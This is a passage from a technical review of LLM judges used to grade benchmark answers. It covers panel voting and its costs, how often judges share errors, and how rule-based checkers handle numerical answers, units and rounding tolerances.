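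If every judge's verdict is fixed, this gives exactly the same result as asking all three. Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the verdicts, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". A full majority vote accepts the answer when $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \geq 2$. There are two cases:

- If $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, the sum is at least 2 whatever the third judge says, so the majority accepts. If $v_1 = v_2 = 0$, the sum is at most 1, so the majority rejects. Either way, the result is the verdict the two judges share, which is what CLEV returns.
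- If $v_1 \neq v_2$, the sum is $1 + v_3$. The majority accepts if $v_3 = 1$ and rejects if $v_3 = 0$. The result is the third judge's verdict, which is also what CLEV returns.

"Fixed" means that the third judge would give the same verdict whether or not the other two had disagreed. This isn't the case if the third judge reads their explanations before deciding. If a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the two methods can differ on a particular answer, but each outcome has the same probability under both methods as long as the judges answer independently. The proof also assumes that every verdict is yes or no. With a third option such as "unknown", three judges can give three different verdicts, leaving no majority.

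It follows that CLEV can save money but cannot be more accurate than an ordinary vote among the same judges. The saving depends on how often the first two disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the answers, then

$$\text{calls per answer} = 2 + d, \qquad \text{share of calls saved} = \frac{1-d}{3}$$

Badshah and Sajjad used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges. The judges' disagreement rate reached 20.3% on TriviaQA and 44.3% on FreshQA, a dataset of questions about changing facts and recent events. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers.

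| Disagreement rate | Calls, three judges every time | Calls, CLEV | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 33.3% |
| 20.3% | 3,000 | 2,203 | 26.6% |
| 44.3% | 3,000 | 2,443 | 18.6% |

The order of the judges does not change any verdict, so the evaluator can choose the order that costs least. If the third judge costs ten times as much as each of the others, calling it only when the first two disagree saves 66% if they disagree 20.3% of the time, and 46% if they disagree 44.3% of the time.

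A five-judge panel such as SciEGQA's can also stop as soon as three judges agree. If the first three always agreed, this would take 4,869 calls per model and test condition instead of 8,115. But the evaluator would not learn how the remaining judges would have voted, and so could not tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one or measure how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### CLEV's agreement with people

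Because CLEV gives the same verdicts as a full vote, its results are evidence about three-judge panels. In the version called DAFE, Badshah and Sajjad compared the method's verdicts with the majority verdict of three human graders. GPT-3.5 was the third judge. Based on the study's design, each pairing of a dataset and a tested model should have about 300 answers. The table averages the published kappas over four tested models.

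| Dataset | Containment match | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | CLEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Natural Questions | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

CLEV had the highest kappa in all 16 pairings of a dataset and a tested model. It averaged 0.90, compared with 0.83 for Llama, its best member. That difference is roughly 10 answers in 300 when half the answers are correct, and it is too consistent to be luck. This is the best evidence that a panel can clearly beat its best member. CLEV also beat DeepSeek-V3, a larger and newer judge outside the panel, which averaged 0.80.

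Some of the figures should be treated with caution, because the 2024 study got very different results on TriviaQA with the same three judges and three of the same tested models. Mistral 7B's kappa as a judge was between 0.79 and 0.89 in the first study and between 0.30 and 0.47 in the second. Badshah and Sajjad point out that most TriviaQA answers in the second study were correct, which lowers kappa. But the mix of correct and incorrect answers was also uneven for two of the three models in the first study. The two studies may have drawn quite different questions or supplied the references differently.

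The FreshQA results are also surprising. The metric here is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and wrong ones. On answers by the model Mixtral, the three judges scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and CLEV scored 0.94. For comparison, if three independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Macro F1 is not the same as accuracy, but a gain this large suggests that the judges' mistakes overlapped less than chance would predict. Other researchers usually find that judges share mistakes, so this result needs replication.

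Together, the two studies make a good case for voting as a precaution, because the panel did well in both. An evaluator who had used the first study to choose a single judge would have picked Mistral 7B, which had the lowest average kappa of the three judges in the second study, at 0.75.

### Self-preference

To test whether judges favour their own answers (self-preference), Verga and colleagues subtracted the accuracy people gave each tested model from the accuracy each judge gave it. On Bamboogle, each of the three tested models that also served as judges got its highest score from itself. A judge that was simply more lenient than the others would give every model its highest score, so general leniency doesn't explain this. The pattern would still arise by chance about one time in 27.

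Badshah and Sajjad (2024) report no significant self-preference and credit the reference answers, which leave a judge less freedom. But Bamboogle's judges saw references too. Badshah and Sajjad's evidence is also mainly discussion and kappas, and kappa does not show whether a judge errs in a model's favour. Llama's lowest kappa on TriviaQA, 0.69, was for its own answers, which could mean that it accepted too many of them or too few. Both studies are small, and neither shows how much self-preference remains when a judge has a reference.

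Across the tested models, the gap between the panel's score and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the smallest of any grader in Verga and colleagues' comparison. GPT-3.5 had the largest, at 6.1 points. The panel's rankings should therefore be more reliable, but 2.2 points is still enough to reorder models with close scores. If the gaps for two models are independent, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

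A panel's protection against one judge's bias is also weakest on hard questions. The second case of the CLEV proof applies to every member of a three-judge panel, so each judge alone decides the result whenever the other two disagree. On FreshQA, GPT-3.5 decided up to 44.3% of a tested model's verdicts in this way. GPT-3.5 was also one of the models under test, so any bias towards its own answers would have had its full effect where the other two judges disagreed. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving out a judge when scoring its own model, but slightly different panels then score different models.

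### What a panel costs

At early 2024 prices, Verga and colleagues' three judges together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. Grading 10,000 answers with 1,000-token prompts and one-word verdicts would have cost about $12.50 with the panel and $100 with GPT-4 Turbo.

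The saving came from using small models. Voting added cost, since the panel was necessarily more expensive than Haiku alone, which agreed with people almost as well. A panel of leading models, like SciEGQA's, has no such price advantage over a single judge. Evaluators with a fixed budget therefore have to weigh extra judges against a better single judge, more questions, or more human grading. Given how much prompts mattered in these studies, the money may well be better spent on a few hundred human labels for choosing a prompt. Those labels would also be enough to identify a judge as poor as GPT-3.5 with the wrong prompt, though they might be too few to tell whether Haiku or Command R is better.

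### Tests of newer judges

No one seems to have repeated these comparisons with the leading judges of 2026 on answers graded against a reference. Yu and colleagues used a panel of current models for SciEGQA but did not report how well each judge agreed with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares models with human graders who saw the same reference answers, but it evaluates judges one at a time.

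The closest test, by the software company DataRobot, found no benefit from voting. In *Judging judges*, a consensus of several judges was no more accurate than a single judge or one picked at random for each answer. All three approaches agreed with human labels at most about 96% of the time, and the best results all came from a detailed prompt. A simple prompt with Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, was nearly 20 times cheaper and only a few percentage points less accurate. DataRobot was testing a method for its own use, and the comparison is weak evidence about harder questions. But a limited benefit is plausible at this level of accuracy. If one judge agrees with people on 96% of the answers, a panel can improve on it by at most 4 points, and people may disagree about some of the remaining answers.

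Newer judges are still sensitive to prompts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025), a post from the makers of the evaluation tool Ragas, measured the F1 score of nine judges' verdicts under five prompting methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 87.9 with a plain prompt to 98.2 with an automatically optimised one, the highest score in the test. The same method lowered GPT-4o mini from 84.5 to 51.4 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been the best of the nine with the plain prompt, from 89.5 to 56.6. One prompt may therefore not suit every judge in a panel that mixes large and small models, and anyone using a single judge should test it with the exact prompt the benchmark will use.

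Research on other tasks is mixed. AICET found that majority voting helped only marginally when judges checked feedback on students' programs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that keeping a whole panel can give better-calibrated probabilities than keeping only its most accurate judges. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from April 2026, and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than percent agreement on one benchmark. Neither Li nor Norman tested judges on short answers with a reference.

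The missing experiment would need little human grading. Suppose a panel and its best judge give different verdicts on 3% of the answers, and the panel is right on two thirds of those. The panel is then one point more accurate. Detecting this with 80% probability takes about 70 answers on which the two differ, so the panel and the judge would have to grade roughly 2,300 answers. People would need to grade only the 70 or so answers on which the verdicts differ, because when the verdicts match, the panel and the judge are either both right or both wrong.

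## How often judges make the same mistakes

Researchers have found a lot of overlap in the mistakes judges make, even between models from competing developers. Most of these measurements come from tasks other than comparing an answer with a reference.

### Nine judges that count as two

Kohli tested judges on three natural language inference datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, some people would say that "A man plays guitar on a stage" implies "A musician entertains a crowd", while others would object that the first sentence doesn't mention a crowd. The third dataset, AlphaNLI, asks which of two explanations better connects two observations. Every item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

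The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each labelled 1,000 items per dataset, split equally among items with low, moderate and high disagreement between people. They also picked the better of two responses for 1,000 items from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
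| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel's accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The bottom row comes from a simulation in which Kohli drew the nine votes on each item separately, using the mistakes each judge typically made on items of similar difficulty, and took the majority. On MNLI, the simulated panel beat the real one by 22 points. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not capture how hard an item is for models.

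All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same overall accuracies would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges had made errors independently, about 99.98% would have been right. When the judges disagreed, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. A person who checked only the split verdicts would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to read 681 items.

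As in the question-answering studies, the panel beat its average member, by 4.5 points on MNLI. It beat the best judge on MNLI by only two items, fewer than the 11 on which the vote was tied. On the other datasets the best judge clearly beat the panel, but an evaluator could not have known which judge to choose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, well below the panel.

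Using judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. Pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the stronger judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

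Some of these shared mistakes are debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 35% of people on average had chosen the panel's answer. But disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also estimated that ten randomly chosen people would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, because even people who vote separately all tend to miss the most ambiguous items. A fairer comparison for nine judges is therefore about 4 to 5.5 votes, still roughly twice what the models achieved.

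### Thirty-two judges

Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers on the same three datasets. Many of the models were newer, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the same measure, the 32 judges counted as 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. The effective number of votes had not increased, even with more than three times as many judges.

They also calculated how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion as closely as the panel does. For item $i$, let $h_i$ be the shares of people who chose each label and $\bar p_i$ the shares of judges who did. The matching number of people is

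$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \bar p_i - h_i \rVert^2, \qquad J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert h_i \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $E$ is the panel's squared error and $J$ is the expected squared error of one random person. The 32 judges matched 2.30 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.44 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues project that an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most about four people on any of the three datasets.

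This measure suits surveys of opinion better than yes-or-no scoring. If 60% of people choose the first of two labels and all 32 judges do the same, $J$ is 0.48 and $E$ is 0.32, so the panel counts as only 1.5 people even though its verdict is correct. A third measure, which depends on how varied the judges' errors are but not on their size, gave higher counts of 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50.

Choosing judges more carefully may help more than adding them. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and seven judges on these datasets and on a fourth, in which people had rated online comments for toxicity. For each dataset and panel size, they compared these panels with the one made up of the most accurate individual judges. In every case, another panel was both more accurate and more varied in its errors. Swapping at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the measure of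 variety by 25% to 56%. The models removed had ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy but were largely redundant, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same 1,000 items. An improvement of 0.1 to 1.1 points is 1 to 11 items, and with thousands of candidate panels, some would do that much better by luck. The finding is still a reason not to fill a panel with just the highest-ranked models. Expanding the panel from the five most accurate judges to the seven most accurate lowered its accuracy by about one point on both MNLI and SNLI.

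### Rubrics and clinical judgments

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied five judges that check responses against a list of criteria. Three were inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text.

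The different design still led to mostly the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors Jev was most confident about on criteria with graded levels. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, estimated from how often each model gave the same wrong answer to similar items. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

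A set of essays by English learners suggests how such errors arise. The language models gave the same grade as the human label on only 14% to 30% of items, mostly because they graded too low. One possible reason is that trained raters compared the essays with those of other learners, while the models had only a short description of each level. Raising every grade by one level would have brought the models to between 47% and 60%, around the 51% agreement between two human raters. Voting could not have made that correction, because the judges nearly all erred in the same direction. (The researchers found the best adjustment after seeing the errors, so they have not tested it as a remedy.)

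They also combined the judges into juries that returned the median verdict. No jury was significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge, though an evaluator would need human labels to know which judge that was.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, reached a similar result on a smaller test. Each judge answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 chatbot replies to messages describing delusions or hallucinations, such as whether the reply validated the delusion. This gave 448 verdicts per judge. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for their majority vote. The difference between the majority vote and Gemini is about two verdicts. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other.

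The jury's modest result partly reflects its weaker members, but shared errors also played a part. Suppose half of the correct verdicts are "yes" and each judge errs equally often in both directions. If two judges err independently, the kappa between them is then the product of their kappas with people:

$$\kappa_{12} = \kappa_1 \kappa_2$$

For Gemini and Qwen, this gives a predicted kappa of 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51, but their actual kappa was 0.70. The other two pairs also agreed more than predicted. On these assumptions, the average error correlation was about 0.29, and the three judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. With independent errors, the jury would have had a kappa of about 0.85.

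Judges can also disagree with each other and still share a bias. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked eight leading models where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The models agreed little with each other, yet their preferences differed systematically from people's.

### Repeated votes by one judge

Peng and colleagues also tested six models on a sample of their research reports and coding records to see whether a single judge improves when it votes several times. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. The gains were larger on the coding records, where single verdicts were less stable.

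Taking a majority over more calls makes a judge's usual verdict on an item more likely to be the majority verdict, whether it is right or wrong. If the judge is right on an item 80% of the time, a majority of nine independent calls is right 98% of the time, but if it is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time.

A second model can correct some of the first model's persistent errors if it usually judges those items correctly. An evaluator can check whether it does by running both models several times on a labelled sample and comparing their usual verdicts.

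### Alternatives to a simple majority

Kohli tested three ways of giving some judges more influence than others. The first weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. The second also uses labelled items but gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. The third, the Dawid–Skene method, needs no human labels. It estimates each judge's error rates from provisional labels, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. The table shows how many points of accuracy each rule gained or lost against a simple majority vote, and includes the best single judge for comparison.

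| Rule | Needs human labels | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | No | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Weights based on accuracy | Yes | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weights based on error correlation | Yes | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best single judge | Yes | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Weighting votes by accuracy changed almost nothing because the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI, their accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. If each judge's weight equals its accuracy, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst have 3.30, so the weights can never overturn a five-to-four majority. They can only break ties. This is consistent with the unchanged results on the two datasets with only two options, where nine judges cannot tie.

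Dawid–Skene assumes that judges err independently given the correct label, so it can count a shared error as evidence that the judges are reliable. Weights based on error correlation address this problem, but they are a risky default because they gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, is designed to separate the quality of an answer from other influences that the judges share. According to Kohli, it reduced aggregation error by up to 25% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Kohli did not test it but doubts that it would help much, since judges from different companies were almost as correlated as judges from the same one. That argument isn't decisive, because CARE is meant to handle influences shared by judges from different companies. A bias that affects all the judges in the same way is a harder problem, because it can't be distinguished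 from the truth using their votes alone.

Other methods protect against a malfunctioning judge. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replace the average of the judges' numerical scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the scores. In one test, they changed 30% of the judges' scores to random extreme values. The panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. On unaltered scores, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's.

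For yes-or-no verdicts, this method is just a majority vote. If $k$ of $K$ judges vote 1 and the rest vote 0, the total distance from a point $z$ between 0 and 1 is

$$(K-k)z + k(1-z) = k + (K-2k)z$$

The distance is smallest at $z = 1$ when more than half of the judges vote 1, because $K-2k$ is then negative, and at $z = 0$ when fewer than half do. The method therefore gives the same result as majority voting when judges mark answers correct or incorrect.

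The largest improvements came from correcting for a known bias. AICET's 14 judges rarely detected invalid feedback on students' programs. Majority voting reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A "minority veto", which marked feedback invalid if at least four judges rejected it, reduced that error to 2.8%.

The veto works because these judges seldom reject valid feedback. If the judges erred independently, and each rejected 4% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback, a rule requiring at least eight of the 14 to reject would catch only about 1% of invalid feedback. Requiring at least four would catch 48% of it and wrongly reject just 0.2% of valid feedback. Shared errors would make both rules less effective.

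AICET reduced the maximum error further, to 1.2%, by estimating how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback and adjusting the scores accordingly. This required human-labelled feedback from five different models and about 200 hours of human work. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method adjusts a model's overall score without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

A minority veto would probably be a poor choice for free-form answers with a reference. Judges in several of the studies above rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, and a veto would make that worse. Accepting an answer when a minority of the judges accepts it might work better. An evaluator would have to use labelled answers to set the threshold, because it depends on how strict the judges are.

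### How far this applies to matching answers

None of these experiments measured error correlation on short answers graded against a reference. Most used tasks on which people often disagree. Comparing two short answers is usually easier, so the judges on a panel make fewer mistakes that they could have in common.

More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. The panel was more accurate on RewardBench than on any of the inference datasets, but its judges' errors were also most correlated there. Judges that match answers to references can also make the same mistake when a correct answer is missing from the references.

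On the other hand, some of the strongest recent judges seem to err more independently. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the number of errors two judges share, divided by the number that at least one of them made, independent judges of similar accuracy would have overlapped by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The implied error correlation is between 0.2 and 0.25, below the 0.39 that Kohli found on MNLI. Checking whether a report meets a specific requirement is also more like matching an answer than MNLI's inference task is.

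The earlier question-answering studies allow a rough estimate of how much shared errors limit voting in reference-based grading. In Verga and colleagues' study, kappa with people averaged 0.84 for the individual judges and 0.86 for the panel. If the judges' errors had been independent and half of the answers were correct, the panel would have reached about 0.96, so voting achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. In the CLEV study, kappa rose from 0.79 to 0.90, about three quarters of the possible gain. These estimates are too far apart to show how often judges make the same mistakes, and the judges are now dated.

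Measuring directly how often judges make the same mistakes would take more human labels than Kohli's experiment did. In that experiment, the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 items, but the judges were wrong on about a third of them. A judge with a 5% error rate would make only 10 to 15 mistakes on that many items, and would have to grade about 1,300 answers to make as many as Kohli's judges each made on 200 MNLI items.

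The labels would also have to be very accurate. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the answers and each judge independently misgrades 2%. Whenever a human label is wrong, nearly all the judges disagree with it, so they seem to make the same mistake. Their errors then appear to have a correlation of about 0.48, although the true correlation is zero. Having a second person recheck the answers on which most judges disagree with the human label would remove much of this false correlation.

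## Numerical answers, rounding and unit conversion

A program can determine part of the correct verdict on a numerical answer without human labels. For example, it can confirm that 180 minutes equals 3 hours. But whether an answer is precise enough, or needs a unit at all, depends on rules that benchmark designers have to choose.

### One torque, five answers

Suppose a question asks for a torque in newton metres, and the reference answer is "6.79 N m". Five models answer "6.79", "679 N cm", "5.01 lbf ft" (pound-force feet), "6.8 N m" and "6.79 kN m" (kilonewton metres). The question, the reference answer and the bare "6.79" come from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), and the other four answers are invented.

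A rule-based checker with a relative tolerance reads a number $a$ from the answer and $r$ from the reference, and accepts the answer if

$$|a - r| \le \varepsilon\,|r|$$

The table compares three such checkers with the string metrics. One ignores units, and the other two convert them first.

| Answer | Value in N m | Exact match | Token F1 | Units ignored, ε = 1% | Units converted, ε = 1% | Units converted, ε = 0.01% |
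|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 6.79, if N m is assumed | 0 | 0.5 | Accept | Needs a rule | Needs a rule |
| 679 N cm | 6.79 | 0 | 0.667 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 5.01 lbf ft | 6.793 | 0 | 0 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 6.8 N m | 6.80 | 0 | 0.667 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 6.79 kN m | 6,790 | 0 | 0.667 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Exact match rejects all five, and would need every acceptable form in its list of references. It would also accept "679 N m", which is 100 times too large, because the usual clean-up removes the decimal point from both strings. The same clean-up turns 1.5 into 15, -3 into 3 and 1/2 into 12. Lowercasing also makes millinewton metres (mN m) and meganewton metres (MN m) look the same, although they differ by a factor of a billion.

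For the reference answer "6.79 N m", token F1 gives the same score to "679 N cm", which is correct, and "6.79 kN m", which is 1,000 times too large. No cut-off could therefore accept the first and reject the second.

If the reference answer is in newton metres, a checker that ignores units accepts a wrong answer in kilonewton metres when the number matches, and rejects a correct answer in newton centimetres because the number differs. To grade both correctly, a checker needs a parser for units, a table of conversion factors, a tolerance and a rule for missing units. An LLM judge may be able to supply a conversion factor without a table, such as about 1.356 N m for one pound-force foot, but it still has to do the arithmetic correctly. Its prompt also needs to include the question, which shows whether a particular unit was required, and instructions on rounding. Without these, the prompt doesn't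 specify which units and how much rounding the benchmark allows.

### Equality, rounding and format

Whether two quantities are equal does not depend on the benchmark. 679 N cm is exactly 6.79 N m, and 6.79 kN m is not. (A conversion program can still be too generous. A newton metre has the same dimensions as a joule, so the program would accept "6.79 J", although physicists do not give torques in joules.)

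Someone has to decide how much rounding difference to allow, and the tolerance varies widely between benchmarks. For example, a reference answer of 6.79 N m is 5.008 lbf ft, which a careful model would round to 5.01. But 5.01 lbf ft is 6.7926 N m, so strictly speaking it differs from the reference.

MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, accepts any final answer within 5% of the reference. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) considered this too loose for clinical use. They check a model's arithmetic with a tolerance of 0.05 if the model wrote one decimal place and 0.005 if it wrote two or more. In *StudyBench*, a physics benchmark, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to accept numbers that round to the same value at the reference's precision, and to allow an error of about 2% when the question asks for an estimate. The table applies these rules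 to four answers in newton metres, with 6.79 as the reference.

| Rule | 6.8 | 6.80 | 6.797 | 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Tolerance set by the answer's decimal places | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Same value at the reference's precision | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Within 2%, for estimates | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

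The second rule accepts "6.8" but rejects "6.80", which makes sense if the extra zero is taken to mean greater precision. It is hard to say how much the choice of rule changes a real benchmark score. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical calculations fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under Wang and colleagues' grading, but their method also marks an answer wrong if any step leading to it is wrong.

Decimal-place and relative tolerances each fail on some answers. A tolerance based on decimal places depends on the unit. If the reference is about 6.8 N m, an answer of "0.01 kN m" (10 N m) is 47% too high but still falls within a tolerance of 0.005 kN m. A relative tolerance avoids this problem because converting newtons to kilonewtons scales both sides of the inequality equally. For temperatures, it works only if the scale is fixed, since 1% of 20 °C is 0.2 degrees but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin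 is 2.9 degrees.

Relative tolerances also work poorly for counts and years. With a reference $r$ and a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$, an off-by-one answer passes whenever $|r| \ge 1/\varepsilon$. At a tolerance of 1%, 2004 is accepted when the reference is 2024. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found this flaw in a checker with a tolerance of 0.01%. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. Three other checkers rejected them all.

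Whether an answer may omit its unit depends on the question's wording. Zhao and colleagues accept the bare "6.79" only because the question asked for newton metres. If a model instead answered in newton centimetres, a benchmark that tests physics would probably accept the answer, while one that tests instruction following might not. Either verdict is a grading error only if it breaks the benchmark's own rules.

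### How often rule-based checkers err

Most audits of rule-based checkers come from research on reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model during training when its answers match the references. Benchmarks use many of the same programs. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of the errors that such programs and judges make. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct (precision), and the checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers (recall). On general science questions, recall falls to between 35% and 58%.

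Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They tested three widely used checkers on an open reasoning model's answers. The mathematics questions came from four datasets, and the science set also covers subjects such as finance. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth, and they agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). In one false rejection, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. Recall was lower on harder datasets and on stronger models' answers, so these checkers may penalise better models more.

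A checker that rejects correct answers can greatly lower a model's score. If a model answers 70% of science questions correctly and the checker has a recall of 0.47 and almost perfect precision, the reported accuracy is about 33%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked only at answers that a checker had rejected. A small reasoning model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and the checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models regraded these answers. An answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it, and 38.5% of the rejected answers met that standard.

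The 38.5% leaves out the correct answers that the checker accepted, so it is not the false rejection rate. If the checker rightly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000 or so answers, it rejected about 10% of all correct answers, which fits the recall Huang and colleagues found on mathematics. The 38.5% may also be slightly low, because requiring two judges to agree misses any correct answer that either of them rejects, whereas Xu and colleagues found only one mistake in the 200 recovered answers they checked by hand.

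A language model labelled the false rejections using seven broad classes with 31 subcategories. The most common class was language differences, where the reference or the answer contains ordinary words. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, came second, and notation differences, such as an interval written as an inequality, came third. In one source of problems, Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

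Xin's audit suggests that many of these errors are easy to fix. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was an error and no one had to label anything. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. These percentages are not strictly comparable because each covers only the forms that the checker claims to handle, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a popular checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, adding a full stop after the fraction ½ changed the verdict.

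Settings matter as much as the choice of program. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the same rewrites. One accepted every answer in scientific notation and the other accepted none. When a unit was added at the end, one accepted every answer and the other accepted half. Accepting these answers does not always show that a checker handles units correctly, since one that drops the unit would also accept a wrong unit, as in "6.79 kN m". Two papers that both report using Math-Verify may therefore have scored the same answer differently.

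### How judges and trained verifiers do

Judges can recognise answer formats that no rule covers, but they also accept more wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Youden's J, introduced earlier, was about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. Mathematics suits rules, however, and the judge might have done better than the rules on science questions.

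In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results for numerical answers. They collected over 1.3 million answers from more than 50 models, discarded those that small judges handled easily, and had people label most of the remaining disputed cases. The resulting test, VerifierBench, contains 2,817 answers, 434 of them numerical. They also trained their own judges, called CompassVerifier, partly on errors that people found in other judges' verdicts.

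| Judge | Accuracy on numerical answers | F1 on numerical answers | Accuracy on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 29.5 | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.1% | 31.6 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 66.4 | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2% | 48.9 | 85.4% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 77.0% | 67.5 | 95.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 80.9% | 74.7 | 96.2% |

These numbers are low partly because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases, and partly because the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which makes verdicts that depend on a conversion harder to get right.

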